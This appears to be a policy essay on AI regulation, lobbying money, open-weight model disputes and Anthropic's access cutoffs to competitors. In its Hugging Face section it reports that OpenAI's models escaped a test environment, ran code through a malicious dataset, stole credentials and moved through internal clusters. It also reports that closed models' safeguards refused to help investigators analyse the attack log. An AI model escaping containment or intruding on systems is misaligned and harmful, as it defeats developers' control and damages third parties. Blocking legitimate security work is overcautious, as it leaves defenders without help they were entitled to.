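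The revenue threshold could also allow a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product to train an extremely dangerous model without having to publish a safety framework. The legislature seems to have anticipated this. It declared in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need further legislation.

### Requiring what the leaders already do

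Critics can reply that even a lenient law can favour incumbents. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already established safety frameworks voluntarily. The law therefore added little to Anthropic's costs and more to those of any large competitor without a framework.

Anthropic probably gained very little from transparency laws raising its rivals' costs, because a market leader profits from such a rule only if it pushes prices up. Suppose a competitor with $5 billion in annual revenue has to spend an extra $10 million a year, or 0.2% of its revenue. Because that expense does not grow with sales, the competitor has almost no reason to charge more for its model.

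Anthropic could have gained in two other ways, neither of which requires harming a rival. Before the law, a competitor could save money or time by abandoning its framework, and the others would have felt pressure to do the same. SB 53 makes that harder, which helps any developer that wants to keep its safeguards, whether out of principle or because customers pay for them. Supporting the law may also have improved Anthropic's reputation, much as Philip Morris hoped to improve its own by backing federal regulation.

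Incumbents may have more lasting influence over what counts as good practice. SB 53 requires each framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the largest companies will strongly influence that consensus. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the companies that have it, and that those companies have their own interests in the outcome. The danger is limited so far because a developer only has to explain its approach to these practices, but it would grow if a later law made them compulsory.

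It will be hard to tell whether SB 53 reduces the danger. Incident reports and assessments of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, which is sensible for information that could help an attacker. From January 2027 the state must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Outsiders can read the companies' frameworks but will have trouble checking whether they follow them.

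### The money on both sides

Both sides put large sums into the 2026 elections. The largest industry network, Leading the Future, is a group of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections. It wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Brockman gave as an individual, but he has a stake in how governments treat OpenAI.

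Meta set up its own committees, including two with $45 million and $20 million in unspent funds, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. The tracker also lists Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, among Leading the Future's backers.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to super PACs that favour stronger safeguards. Anthropic restricted that money to educating the public about AI policy, according to a spokesman quoted in an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Its gifts eventually reached $40 million, Gage reports, and Amodei gave to the super PACs personally. The $40 million was less than half a day's revenue for Anthropic in early 2026, so the company could easily have spent it either out of conviction or as an investment in friendly legislators.

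The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not get a clear ally for its money. It may have cared more about warning other legislators than about who won. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, July 2026) described the money as an effort to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them.

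If that was the plan, the November elections set it back. According to Gage, Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. The Democrats whom Public First backed won, including Wiener, who will be able to work on AI law in Congress. But most of the Republicans it backed lost, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so party affiliation mattered much more than AI money. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concluded that AI had not decided most people's votes, but expected members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's political committees.

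Supporters of regulation also outspent its opponents. By Gage's count, groups that wanted more regulation spent $44.4 million and Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million. Some of the pro-regulation groups got their money from teachers' unions and Democratic donors, not from Anthropic. It would be misleading to describe the campaign as a rich industry against safety advocates with no money, or as Anthropic against startups that couldn't defend themselves.

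Neither network was fully open about its money. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, although Anthropic announced its own gift. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

### Capture through weak rules or none

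In early 2024, before any of this spending began, Wei and colleagues asked experts which outcomes would amount to capture, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how. Experts mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials think about, in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. These findings are the impressions of a small group and could not show how often the influence worked. Wei and colleagues worried mainly that companies would obtain weak rules or none, which looks well founded after two years in which industry donors financed a campaign to override state laws.

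A federal law that overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them could itself count as regulatory capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. The largest developers would gain most, because they bear nearly all of the two laws' duties. Startups would gain almost nothing, so protecting them is a poor reason to override these two laws.

Supporters of an override have a better argument about the cost of complying with many different state laws. One national standard would save companies money, and small companies would benefit most where the state laws apply to them. For frontier safety, however, New York reduced the problem considerably when it adopted California's revenue threshold. A large developer can now use much the same framework in both states, though it has to meet New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

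Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic opposes a federal override without adequate safeguards and cited this as a reason for its first donation to Public First Action. Yet the federal bill Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would have overridden state rules on disclosure and incident reporting in exchange for outside evaluations with no set standards. Anthropic was therefore closer to Leading the Future's position on this issue than its donations suggest, and both positions would have spared large developers from stricter state laws.

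## The fight over open-weight models

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require little of companies that publish their models' weights. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering much harsher measures against powerful open-weight models, and nearly every large AI company took a side. The best of these models came from China.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over its price and use. Any company with servers can offer the model to customers, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) explains. A closed developer also has to recover what it spent on training, so a free model of similar quality threatens its profits. The developer of an open model also cannot monitor or recall downloaded copies. A company trying to protect its prices and a company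 afraid that someone will use a model to engineer a pathogen could therefore ask for the same restrictions on open weights.

### Marginal risk

Companies and governments had already argued about open weights in 2023 and 2024, when Meta was publishing its Llama models to compete with closed systems. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) compared a model to a general-purpose computer, since no manufacturer can guarantee that nobody will use its computers to send a blackmail threat. The paper argued that a law demanding such a guarantee for models would in practice forbid developers to release weights, leaving the public with only a narrow service that the developer controlled.

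The US Commerce Department asked for comments on open weights in early 2024. OpenAI (2024) replied that developers should assess very expensive models for catastrophic risks whether or not they planned to publish the weights. It added two points that make open models harder to assess: testers should examine versions of the model that an attacker might create, and the developer may be unable to rely on safeguards outside the model, because users can remove them.

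On 30 July 2024, the department reported that it did not have enough evidence of "marginal risks" to justify restrictions, but it did not rule out future ones, according to R Street Institute's *Regulators are misguided in efforts to restrict open-source AI*. Marginal risk is the danger that publishing a model adds to what people could already do with closed models, older open ones and search engines. If the chance of a major AI-assisted attack this year is 1% without a new open model and 1.2% with it, the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points, and the model's benefits have to outweigh only that increase.

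This sensibly avoids blaming open models for dangers that would exist anyway. Its weakness is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten models that each add 0.2 points would raise the risk from 1% to 3%, even though no single release looked alarming. In June, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far they trail American ones.

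The marginal risk of an open model also depends on how soon it follows a comparable closed model. If a closed model can find software flaws two years before any open model can, defenders have two years to fix them. In July 2026, that gap suddenly looked much shorter.

### Kimi K3 and Dean Ball's prediction

On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, estimated in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the lag behind the best closed models had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months.

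Within days Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had recently become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, responded on X. He praised K3 but called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they discourage investment in better models. He thought a world dominated by them would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026), he also guessed that the administration would eventually realise it did not have to ban Chinese models, because it could direct agencies to create enough fear and doubt that regulated companies would avoid them on their own.

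Such a campaign would be an unusually easy way to raise rivals' costs. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes the legal obstacles to an outright ban. Putting a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what Americans may export to that company, but does not stop them from downloading a free file. A ban under emergency economic powers would run into an exemption for informational materials, which courts used in 2020 to block parts of the TikTok restrictions. An official warning avoids these problems. A bank's compliance officer who ignores the warning risks being blamed for any later breach, and the officials who wrote it never have to prove that the model is dangerous.

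Ball later said he was predicting this campaign, not recommending it. His original wording supports this, and Lambert described him as personally supportive of open models. But Ball's employer stood to gain if the prediction came true, and many readers took it as advice.

Officials had already considered most of the available measures, according to an Axios report of 20 July that PPC Land (2026) summarises. In 2025 the Commerce Department had discussed putting several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List and had circulated draft supply-chain rules. Two security offices had considered an advisory about Chinese developers. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all these efforts.

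One of Axios's sources said that leading AI companies or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with a proposal to ban open-source models. If true, this would be the most direct evidence that incumbents were trying to use the government against open competitors. But the source was anonymous and did not name the companies, and "allies" could cover almost anyone. Agency warnings also had supporters that don't sell models, including CNAS, which had recommended cybersecurity alerts about Chinese AI a month before Ball's post.

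David Sacks agreed with the accusation against the closed developers, writing that they "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition" and that using regulatory uncertainty as a weapon was unacceptable. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework. The company had not described that framework in detail.

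Ball's economic claim was partly right. Lambert agreed that open models reduce closed developers' profits and therefore their investment in new models, but he thought society would benefit because AI would spread more widely and fewer companies would control it. Stout answered that free software such as Linux had not ended private investment in computing, and that customers would keep paying for the best closed models if they were worth the extra money.

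Some of Ball's defenders compared K3 to dumping, in which a state-backed exporter sells below cost until its competitors fail and then raises prices. Stout found this implausible because a company that gives its model away can hardly charge more for it later. But under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. When the weights came out on 27 July, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven hosts already offering the model, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot may therefore be able to earn money from its competitors' sales. Customers who have downloaded older models can keep using them under the original terms, which limits how much Moonshot can charge.

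### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations published a letter asking policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. The first signatories listed in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) included Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mozilla, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. They argued that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training their own, create competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier.

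The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", partly because modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find and repair weaknesses in an open model. They also thought it dangerous to concentrate advanced AI in a few closed systems, which can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) noted that the letter did not mention China or Moonshot.

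OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories, but both joined over the weekend. The list had grown to 235 companies by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Amazon and SpaceX eventually signed, but Anthropic never did.

OpenAI signed the letter days after its warnings in Washington. The two are compatible, since a company can oppose sweeping restrictions and still want tests for the most powerful models, which is roughly what OpenAI told the Commerce Department in 2024. But the letter committed no one to publishing a model or opposing a particular bill. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* argued that OpenAI would give up very little by endorsing the letter publicly and could still work against it in private. As a venture capital firm, Foundation Capital has its own interest in cheap models for startups, but it is right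 that the signature is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if Congress proposed real limits.

### What the signatories stood to gain

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that a company's source of revenue predicted its position on open-weight models fairly well. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to open and closed developers and to the companies that host their models, so it gains whenever people use more AI, whoever made the model.

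Suppose a closed developer charges $10 for a task that takes $4 of computing, leaving it $6. A free model pushes the price down to $5, and customers run two and a half times as many tasks in response. Spending on computing rises from $4 to $10, while what is left for the model's seller falls from $6 to $2.50. Stout calls this the familiar strategy of "commoditizing a complement", or making a product cheap so that people buy more of whatever they use with it.

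The signatories also asked the government to expand access to computing for startups and researchers. This might be good policy, but much of the money would probably go to Nvidia. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon can rent out servers for open models that they did not pay to train. Startups and their investors want cheaper models. Lambert's July ranking of the best models marked Moonshot's and Zhipu's as open-weight but not Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, so Meta's interest is less obvious than it was in 2024.

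These interests make it hard to treat the letter as independent evidence that open models are safe, though they don't make the signatories' arguments false. The number of signatories adds little evidence, because so many of them buy models or sell the equipment that runs them. Few of them would have to pay for the damage if someone else's model caused a disaster.

### Anthropic's refusal

Dario Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He opposed barring American companies from using Chinese models, arguing that terrorists and hostile governments are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He added that such a rule would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal".

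Amodei's greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, whether or not it published the weights. To prevent this, he wanted tighter controls on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation. He also feared that someone would use a model for a cyberattack or biological attack, so he proposed mandatory safety tests before release for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". He wanted to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

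He agreed with the letter about competition and customer control but not about defence. He argued that a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years. The signatories' comparison with open-source software doesn't resolve this problem, because a programmer can fix a software flaw in a day and send the fix to millions of computers, but nobody can do that for the human immune system.

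Anthropic depends entirely on closed models, so its refusal to sign fits its commercial interest. But OpenAI and Google also sell mostly closed models, and they signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* described Anthropic as increasingly isolated from developers and policymakers. Signing would have been an easy way to reduce that isolation without changing its products. Its refusal is some evidence that Amodei believed what he wrote, though it does not show that his proposal would be harmless to competitors.

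AI safety groups, the Baptists in Yandle's terms, were not campaigning for a ban either, according to the blogger Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to them. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most had stayed quietly neutral, as he had. He expected criminals to use open models for hacking, but thought the government would react after the first serious attacks, before the damage became catastrophic. Philippe Lemoine, whom The AI Daily Brief quotes, instead saw a coalition of industry lobbyists, foreign-policy hawks and safety advocates pushing the administration to rein in Chinese models.

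### Whether an equal test is equal in effect

Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt (2026), accused Amodei of opposing a ban on open models while supporting a ban on the conditions that make good ones possible. He acknowledged that mandatory testing would apply to Claude too, but warned that it could become box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. He also argued that if tests catch dangerous models, a crackdown on distillation adds no safety and only blocks cheaper competitors.

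His argument about distillation overlooks Amodei's main fear, because a safety test would not stop a hostile government from using a powerful model itself. His argument about cost depends on which companies are exempt. Under the financial limits in Anthropic's June framework, most startups that publish weights would have paid nothing, while Meta would have had to submit its models.

A more serious problem is that testing can favor closed models even if it is free. A closed model and an open model might be equally good at breaking into computers. The closed developer could pass the test by adding filters that block dangerous requests and watching for misuse. The open developer can train its model to refuse the same requests, but users can train the refusals away. If testers examine the open model as an attacker would modify it, as OpenAI recommended in 2024, it fails.

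Safeguards are the main difference between Anthropic's own Fable 5, which it sells widely, and Mythos 5. An open-weight developer could not maintain that difference, because users would soon remove the safeguards from any model it published. The test would therefore reserve the most capable models for companies that keep their weights private. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* makes the same complaint about licensing and liability rules.

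If testers miss a danger in a closed model, its developer can add a filter or switch the model off, but the developer of an open model can't do either to copies people have already downloaded. A careful regulator would therefore probably demand more evidence from open developers, and producing it would take them more time and money.

The same test is therefore unlikely to affect open and closed models equally. As with SB 1047's duty of care, though, much of the unequal effect comes from a real difference in the hazard. It would be more suspicious if Amodei had rejected a rule that protected the public equally well and shut out fewer models, but he did not. He wrote that testing should determine whether open models pose more risk, and he pointed to research on training methods that might make them safer.

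He did not say what standard an open model would have to meet. If testers measured marginal risk, they could approve an open model once attackers already had something equally capable, and would block very few. If they measured absolute ability, they might block every leading open model from then on. Alexander found Anthropic's statement ambiguous for a related reason: the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Amodei's praise for harmless ones might soon apply to none of the best open models.

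In September 2026, an American frontier developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The committee did not name the developer, which presumably competes with Zhipu, but a US government standards agency rated Zhipu's model the most capable open model yet at hacking. Zhipu's model would have failed the standard that Anthropic applied to Mythos Preview in April.

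But no American test could have stopped Zhipu from publishing it. Amodei admitted that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese government would need to take part. He thought it might, because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. Until it does, mandatory tests would delay or block American open models while anyone could still download the Chinese ones. This would do little for safety and hurt the American companies trying to offer an alternative.

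### The break-in at Hugging Face

Supporters of open weights got a new example on 16 July, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The agent used a malicious dataset to run its own code, stole credentials, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the security incident. It first tried leading closed models through their APIs, but the requests contained real attack commands, and the safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Using its own servers also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company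 (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

Five days after the announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face's servers after escaping from a test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. A closed developer had lost control of its models, and closed models had then refused to help Hugging Face. This supports the signatories' claim that closed systems can fail in dangerous ways and that defenders benefit from a model they can run themselves.

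Still, this is one incident, and Hugging Face has a business interest in open models and signed the letter. The company wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on closed models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an attack. Closed developers could solve much of the problem by verifying security teams in advance and giving them fewer restrictions, although a victim would still have to send its secrets to another company.

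Attackers can use open models too. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Neither incident shows whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall. Researchers would need to know how many attacks would have succeeded without open models, which is the marginal-risk question again.

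### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. They compared these models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

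Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen made 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, having companies record which models their products contain, and starting an American open-weight initiative. The proposed restrictions are much narrower than a general ban. They also fit fairly well with one of the chairmen's concerns, that a Chinese model might behave differently from American ones in ways ordinary tests miss, which matters more in a power grid than in a food-delivery app.

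It fits their concern about hacking less well, because a criminal does not need a federal contract to download a model. Amodei raised this objection to such restrictions in July. Such a restriction might, however, have prevented a contractor in Hugging Face's position from using GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack.

The direct harm from restricting Chinese models would fall mostly on the American companies that use them. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company pays the Chinese developers anything for the models, so a restriction would not reduce the developers' revenue from either company.

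The investigation resembles the pressure that Ball predicted. The committees questioned DoorDash about a Chinese model roughly a week after the July letter, which DoorDash signed. But they had begun investigating other companies in April, so the timing is weak evidence of retaliation. In September, the National Security Agency and two other federal agencies issued a joint advisory, which the chairmen used in their report. Companies that read such documents may well drop Chinese models before any law requires it. That would match the effect Ball predicted, but it would not show that the officials had exaggerated the danger or that OpenAI had asked them to act.

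During the investigation, the chairmen consulted frontier AI developers, who would gain if customers had to replace Chinese models with closed American ones. But the chairmen found that no American open model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance, and they called for a national effort to build some. A closed developer trying to protect its prices would have been unlikely to ask for that. If Congress adopts the restrictions but neglects the effort to build American open models, contractors and infrastructure companies that now run a free model will probably have to buy access from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

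## Anthropic's cutoffs of Windsurf, OpenAI and outside agent programs

API customers, unlike companies that run open-weight models themselves, depend on the developer to keep supplying them. Between June 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude for the coding tool Windsurf, for OpenAI, and for subscribers who ran Claude inside other developers' agent programs. Anthropic sells its own coding agent, Claude Code, so each restriction affected a competitor or a competing product.

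### Windsurf

Windsurf makes a program in which an AI model writes and edits code alongside the user. According to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), by April 2025 the company had annualized revenue of $100 million, and its default model was based on Claude. In early May, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion.

About four weeks later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose nearly all its direct capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet Thinking. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company got less than five days' notice, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*. The company's own announcement, Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), said it got less than a week.

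Windsurf looked for capacity from other companies that host Claude. It stopped offering the three models directly to free and trial users, who could still use them by supplying their own API key. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay Anthropic for the capacity. Ramzanali and Rajan cite media reports that some frustrated users left for a competitor.

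Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision at a conference on 5 June. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to use what it had for lasting partnerships.

Later events suggest that OpenAI was the more important reason. Its purchase of Windsurf fell through, and in July Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, announced on 14 July that it would buy the rest of the company. Two days later, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The change of buyer is a simpler explanation than new capacity, though Anthropic may have added some in those six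 weeks. Devin also competes with Claude Code, so Anthropic was apparently not trying to cut off every competing coding tool.

Kaplan's quoted explanation was only that Anthropic did not want to supply its main competitor. Anthropic could also have worried that OpenAI, as Windsurf's owner, would use its access to distil Claude, which would have been a reasonable commercial concern.

The cutoff mostly hurt Windsurf and its users. It had little effect on OpenAI, which did not own Windsurf and never acquired it. It probably also made other startups more nervous about depending on Claude, which hurts Anthropic because they can turn to its competitors.

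### OpenAI

On 1 August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API that Tuesday. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic spokesman Christopher Nulty said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code ahead of the launch of GPT-5, which he called "a direct violation of our terms of service".

OpenAI did not publicly dispute that its staff had used Claude, but said that testing other companies' models is standard in the industry and helps improve safety. Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, called the decision disappointing because OpenAI's API remained open to Anthropic (Briefly, *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude*). Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations (Ha, 2025, *Anthropic cuts off OpenAI’s access to its Claude models*).

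The two companies seem to have been talking about different uses. WIRED's sources described OpenAI connecting Claude to internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's models at coding, writing and safety. OpenAI defended that use, and Anthropic said it would still allow it but objected to OpenAI's engineers using Claude Code in their work. Neither company published records of how much OpenAI used Claude for each purpose, so outsiders cannot check whether the breach was serious or just a convenient reason to cut off access.

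The cutoff is weak evidence that Anthropic was trying to hold OpenAI back. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, so losing access to Claude nine days earlier can't have delayed it much, and OpenAI had its own coding models. But Anthropic does badly on the self-application test, because it could still buy access to OpenAI's models after it stopped selling OpenAI access to Claude.

The following January, Anthropic similarly stopped xAI from using Claude through the coding tool Cursor, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*. Cursor kept its access, but Ramzanali and Rajan objected that Anthropic had blocked its customer's customer.

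### Subscriptions inside other companies' programs

The third restriction was more about price than access. Anthropic's API customers pay for each token, while Claude subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for use up to a limit. Some subscribers used their Claude login in outside agent programs, often called harnesses, which let a model run commands and carry out long tasks. OpenCode, for example, is an open-source coding agent, and OpenClaw runs more general agents.

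These programs could use far more computing than a person typing questions. A $20 subscription could run agents through OpenClaw that would have cost hundreds of dollars at API prices, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions*. If such a user consumes $300 of Claude at API prices, and the computing costs Anthropic a third of that, Anthropic spends $100 to serve a customer who pays $20.

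In January 2026, Anthropic began blocking outside programs that posed as Claude Code to use subscription logins. The block disrupted OpenCode, and Anthropic acknowledged that its filters had mistakenly banned some accounts. It later updated its documentation to forbid using subscription logins in any other product. After developers protested, it said nothing was changing, according to Engineer's Codex.

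On 4 April, Anthropic's subscription plans stopped covering use through outside harnesses, starting with OpenClaw. Anthropic told subscribers in an email, reproduced in *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, that they would have to pay separately for this use. It blamed the "outsized strain" these tools put on its systems and wrote that it had to prioritise customers using its core products. It offered subscribers a one-time credit and discounts of up to 30%.

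Some users faced costs up to 50 times higher, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. His new job makes rivalry with OpenAI a possible motive for Anthropic's decision, but Anthropic had started blocking outside programs before he joined OpenAI, and the April policy covered all such programs.

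Capacity is a believable reason, since a flat price only works if most customers use much less than their limit. But it does not explain why Anthropic exempted its own products. A subscriber who ran Claude Code all day kept the full allowance, while someone who used OpenClaw for ten minutes had to pay extra. A lower limit on heavy use of any program would have saved computing without favouring Claude Code, though it would also have annoyed many more of Anthropic's customers.

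Anthropic then retreated, announcing in May that subscribers could use outside programs again, but with a separate monthly credit that would not roll over. On 15 June it paused that change as well. Use of third-party apps would still count against ordinary subscription limits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). On 7 October it added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans but did not change the subscription rule. OpenClaw tells its users that Anthropic staff have said OpenClaw's way of using Claude is allowed again.

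Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page still forbids outside developers to offer a Claude login in their own applications or send their users' requests through subscription accounts, though a subscriber can sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code that another company hosts. *Log in to your Claude account* also prohibits programs that misrepresent their identity to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic published each of these rules but changed them so often that a small developer would have struggled to plan around them.

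None of these notices cited safety as a reason for the April restriction. Anthropic could have made a safety argument, because an agent with access to someone's files and email can do serious damage. But it offered the same customers the same use of the same model at a higher price, which would be hard to explain if safety were the reason.

### What the contracts forbid

Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from using Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. The terms also forbid reverse engineering or duplicating the service.

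Anthropic's main competitors have similar clauses, though theirs focus on competing models. OpenAI's business terms in 2025 barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing AI models, with a small exception for tools, such as classifiers, that the customer kept to itself. Google's terms for the Gemini API barred developers from using it to build models that compete with it. OpenAI was complaining about a rule much like its own, although it had not enforced its own rule against Anthropic.

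All three companies' terms cover a customer that trains a rival chatbot on the answers it has bought. It is less clear whether they cover other cases, especially under Anthropic's wording, which extends to competing products as well as competing models.

Read literally, Anthropic's clause could cover anyone who builds a coding assistant on Claude, because the assistant competes with Claude Code. Anthropic sold Claude to Windsurf and Cursor anyway, so it evidently did not read the clause that way or chose not to enforce it. The clause's scope also grows as Anthropic enters new markets. A startup selling legal research software built on Claude might comply until Anthropic launches its own legal product, and then be in breach without having changed anything.

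A customer may also be in breach if it uses Claude to help build a competing product without training on Claude's answers. For example, an engineer at a rival laboratory might ask Claude Code to fix a bug in the software that trains the laboratory's next model. Anthropic seems to have accused OpenAI of roughly this. If the same engineer used Claude to fix the company's payroll system, that would not help build a competing product.

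The terms are least clear about evaluation. A laboratory that only publishes Claude's score on a test has not built a competing product. But if the test shows that the laboratory's own model is worse than Claude at writing database code, and the laboratory collects more training data to catch up, the test has contributed to a competing product. A strict reading of the terms would forbid most of the comparisons that developers routinely make, including ones that reveal safety problems. Earlier that summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had tested each other's models for safety by agreement.

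Anthropic's exception for benchmarking and safety evaluation avoids the most serious form of this problem. But the company announced it in a statement to a journalist, so it depends on Anthropic's goodwill and protects evaluators less than a contract term would. A laboratory planning to publish embarrassing results about Claude would have reason to worry about losing access.

A court might well read these clauses more narrowly than the suppliers do. Suppliers seldom have to test their reading in court, because they can usually stop selling to a customer even if it has broken no rule.

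### The American right to refuse

American antitrust law generally lets a company choose its customers. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a business with no purpose of creating or maintaining a monopoly may decide for itself whom to deal with. A company can usually refuse to supply its main competitor simply because it prefers not to, provided that it decides alone and not in agreement with other suppliers.

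Even a monopolist has considerable freedom to refuse to deal with rivals. Verizon controlled local telephone lines in New York, and a telecommunications law required it to share them with competitors. A customer of one competitor sued under antitrust law, alleging that Verizon filled its rivals' orders slowly. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected the claim, reasoning that forcing companies to share what they have built may discourage them and their rivals from investing, and that courts are badly placed to set the price and terms.

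The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen, Colorado, and for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. Then it ended the joint ticket and refused to sell its competitor lift tickets even at the full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had abandoned a profitable arrangement and given up sales without a convincing business reason. The company presumably expected to earn the money back once its competitor was weaker. In *Trinko*, the Court described this case as at or near the limit of what the law forbids.

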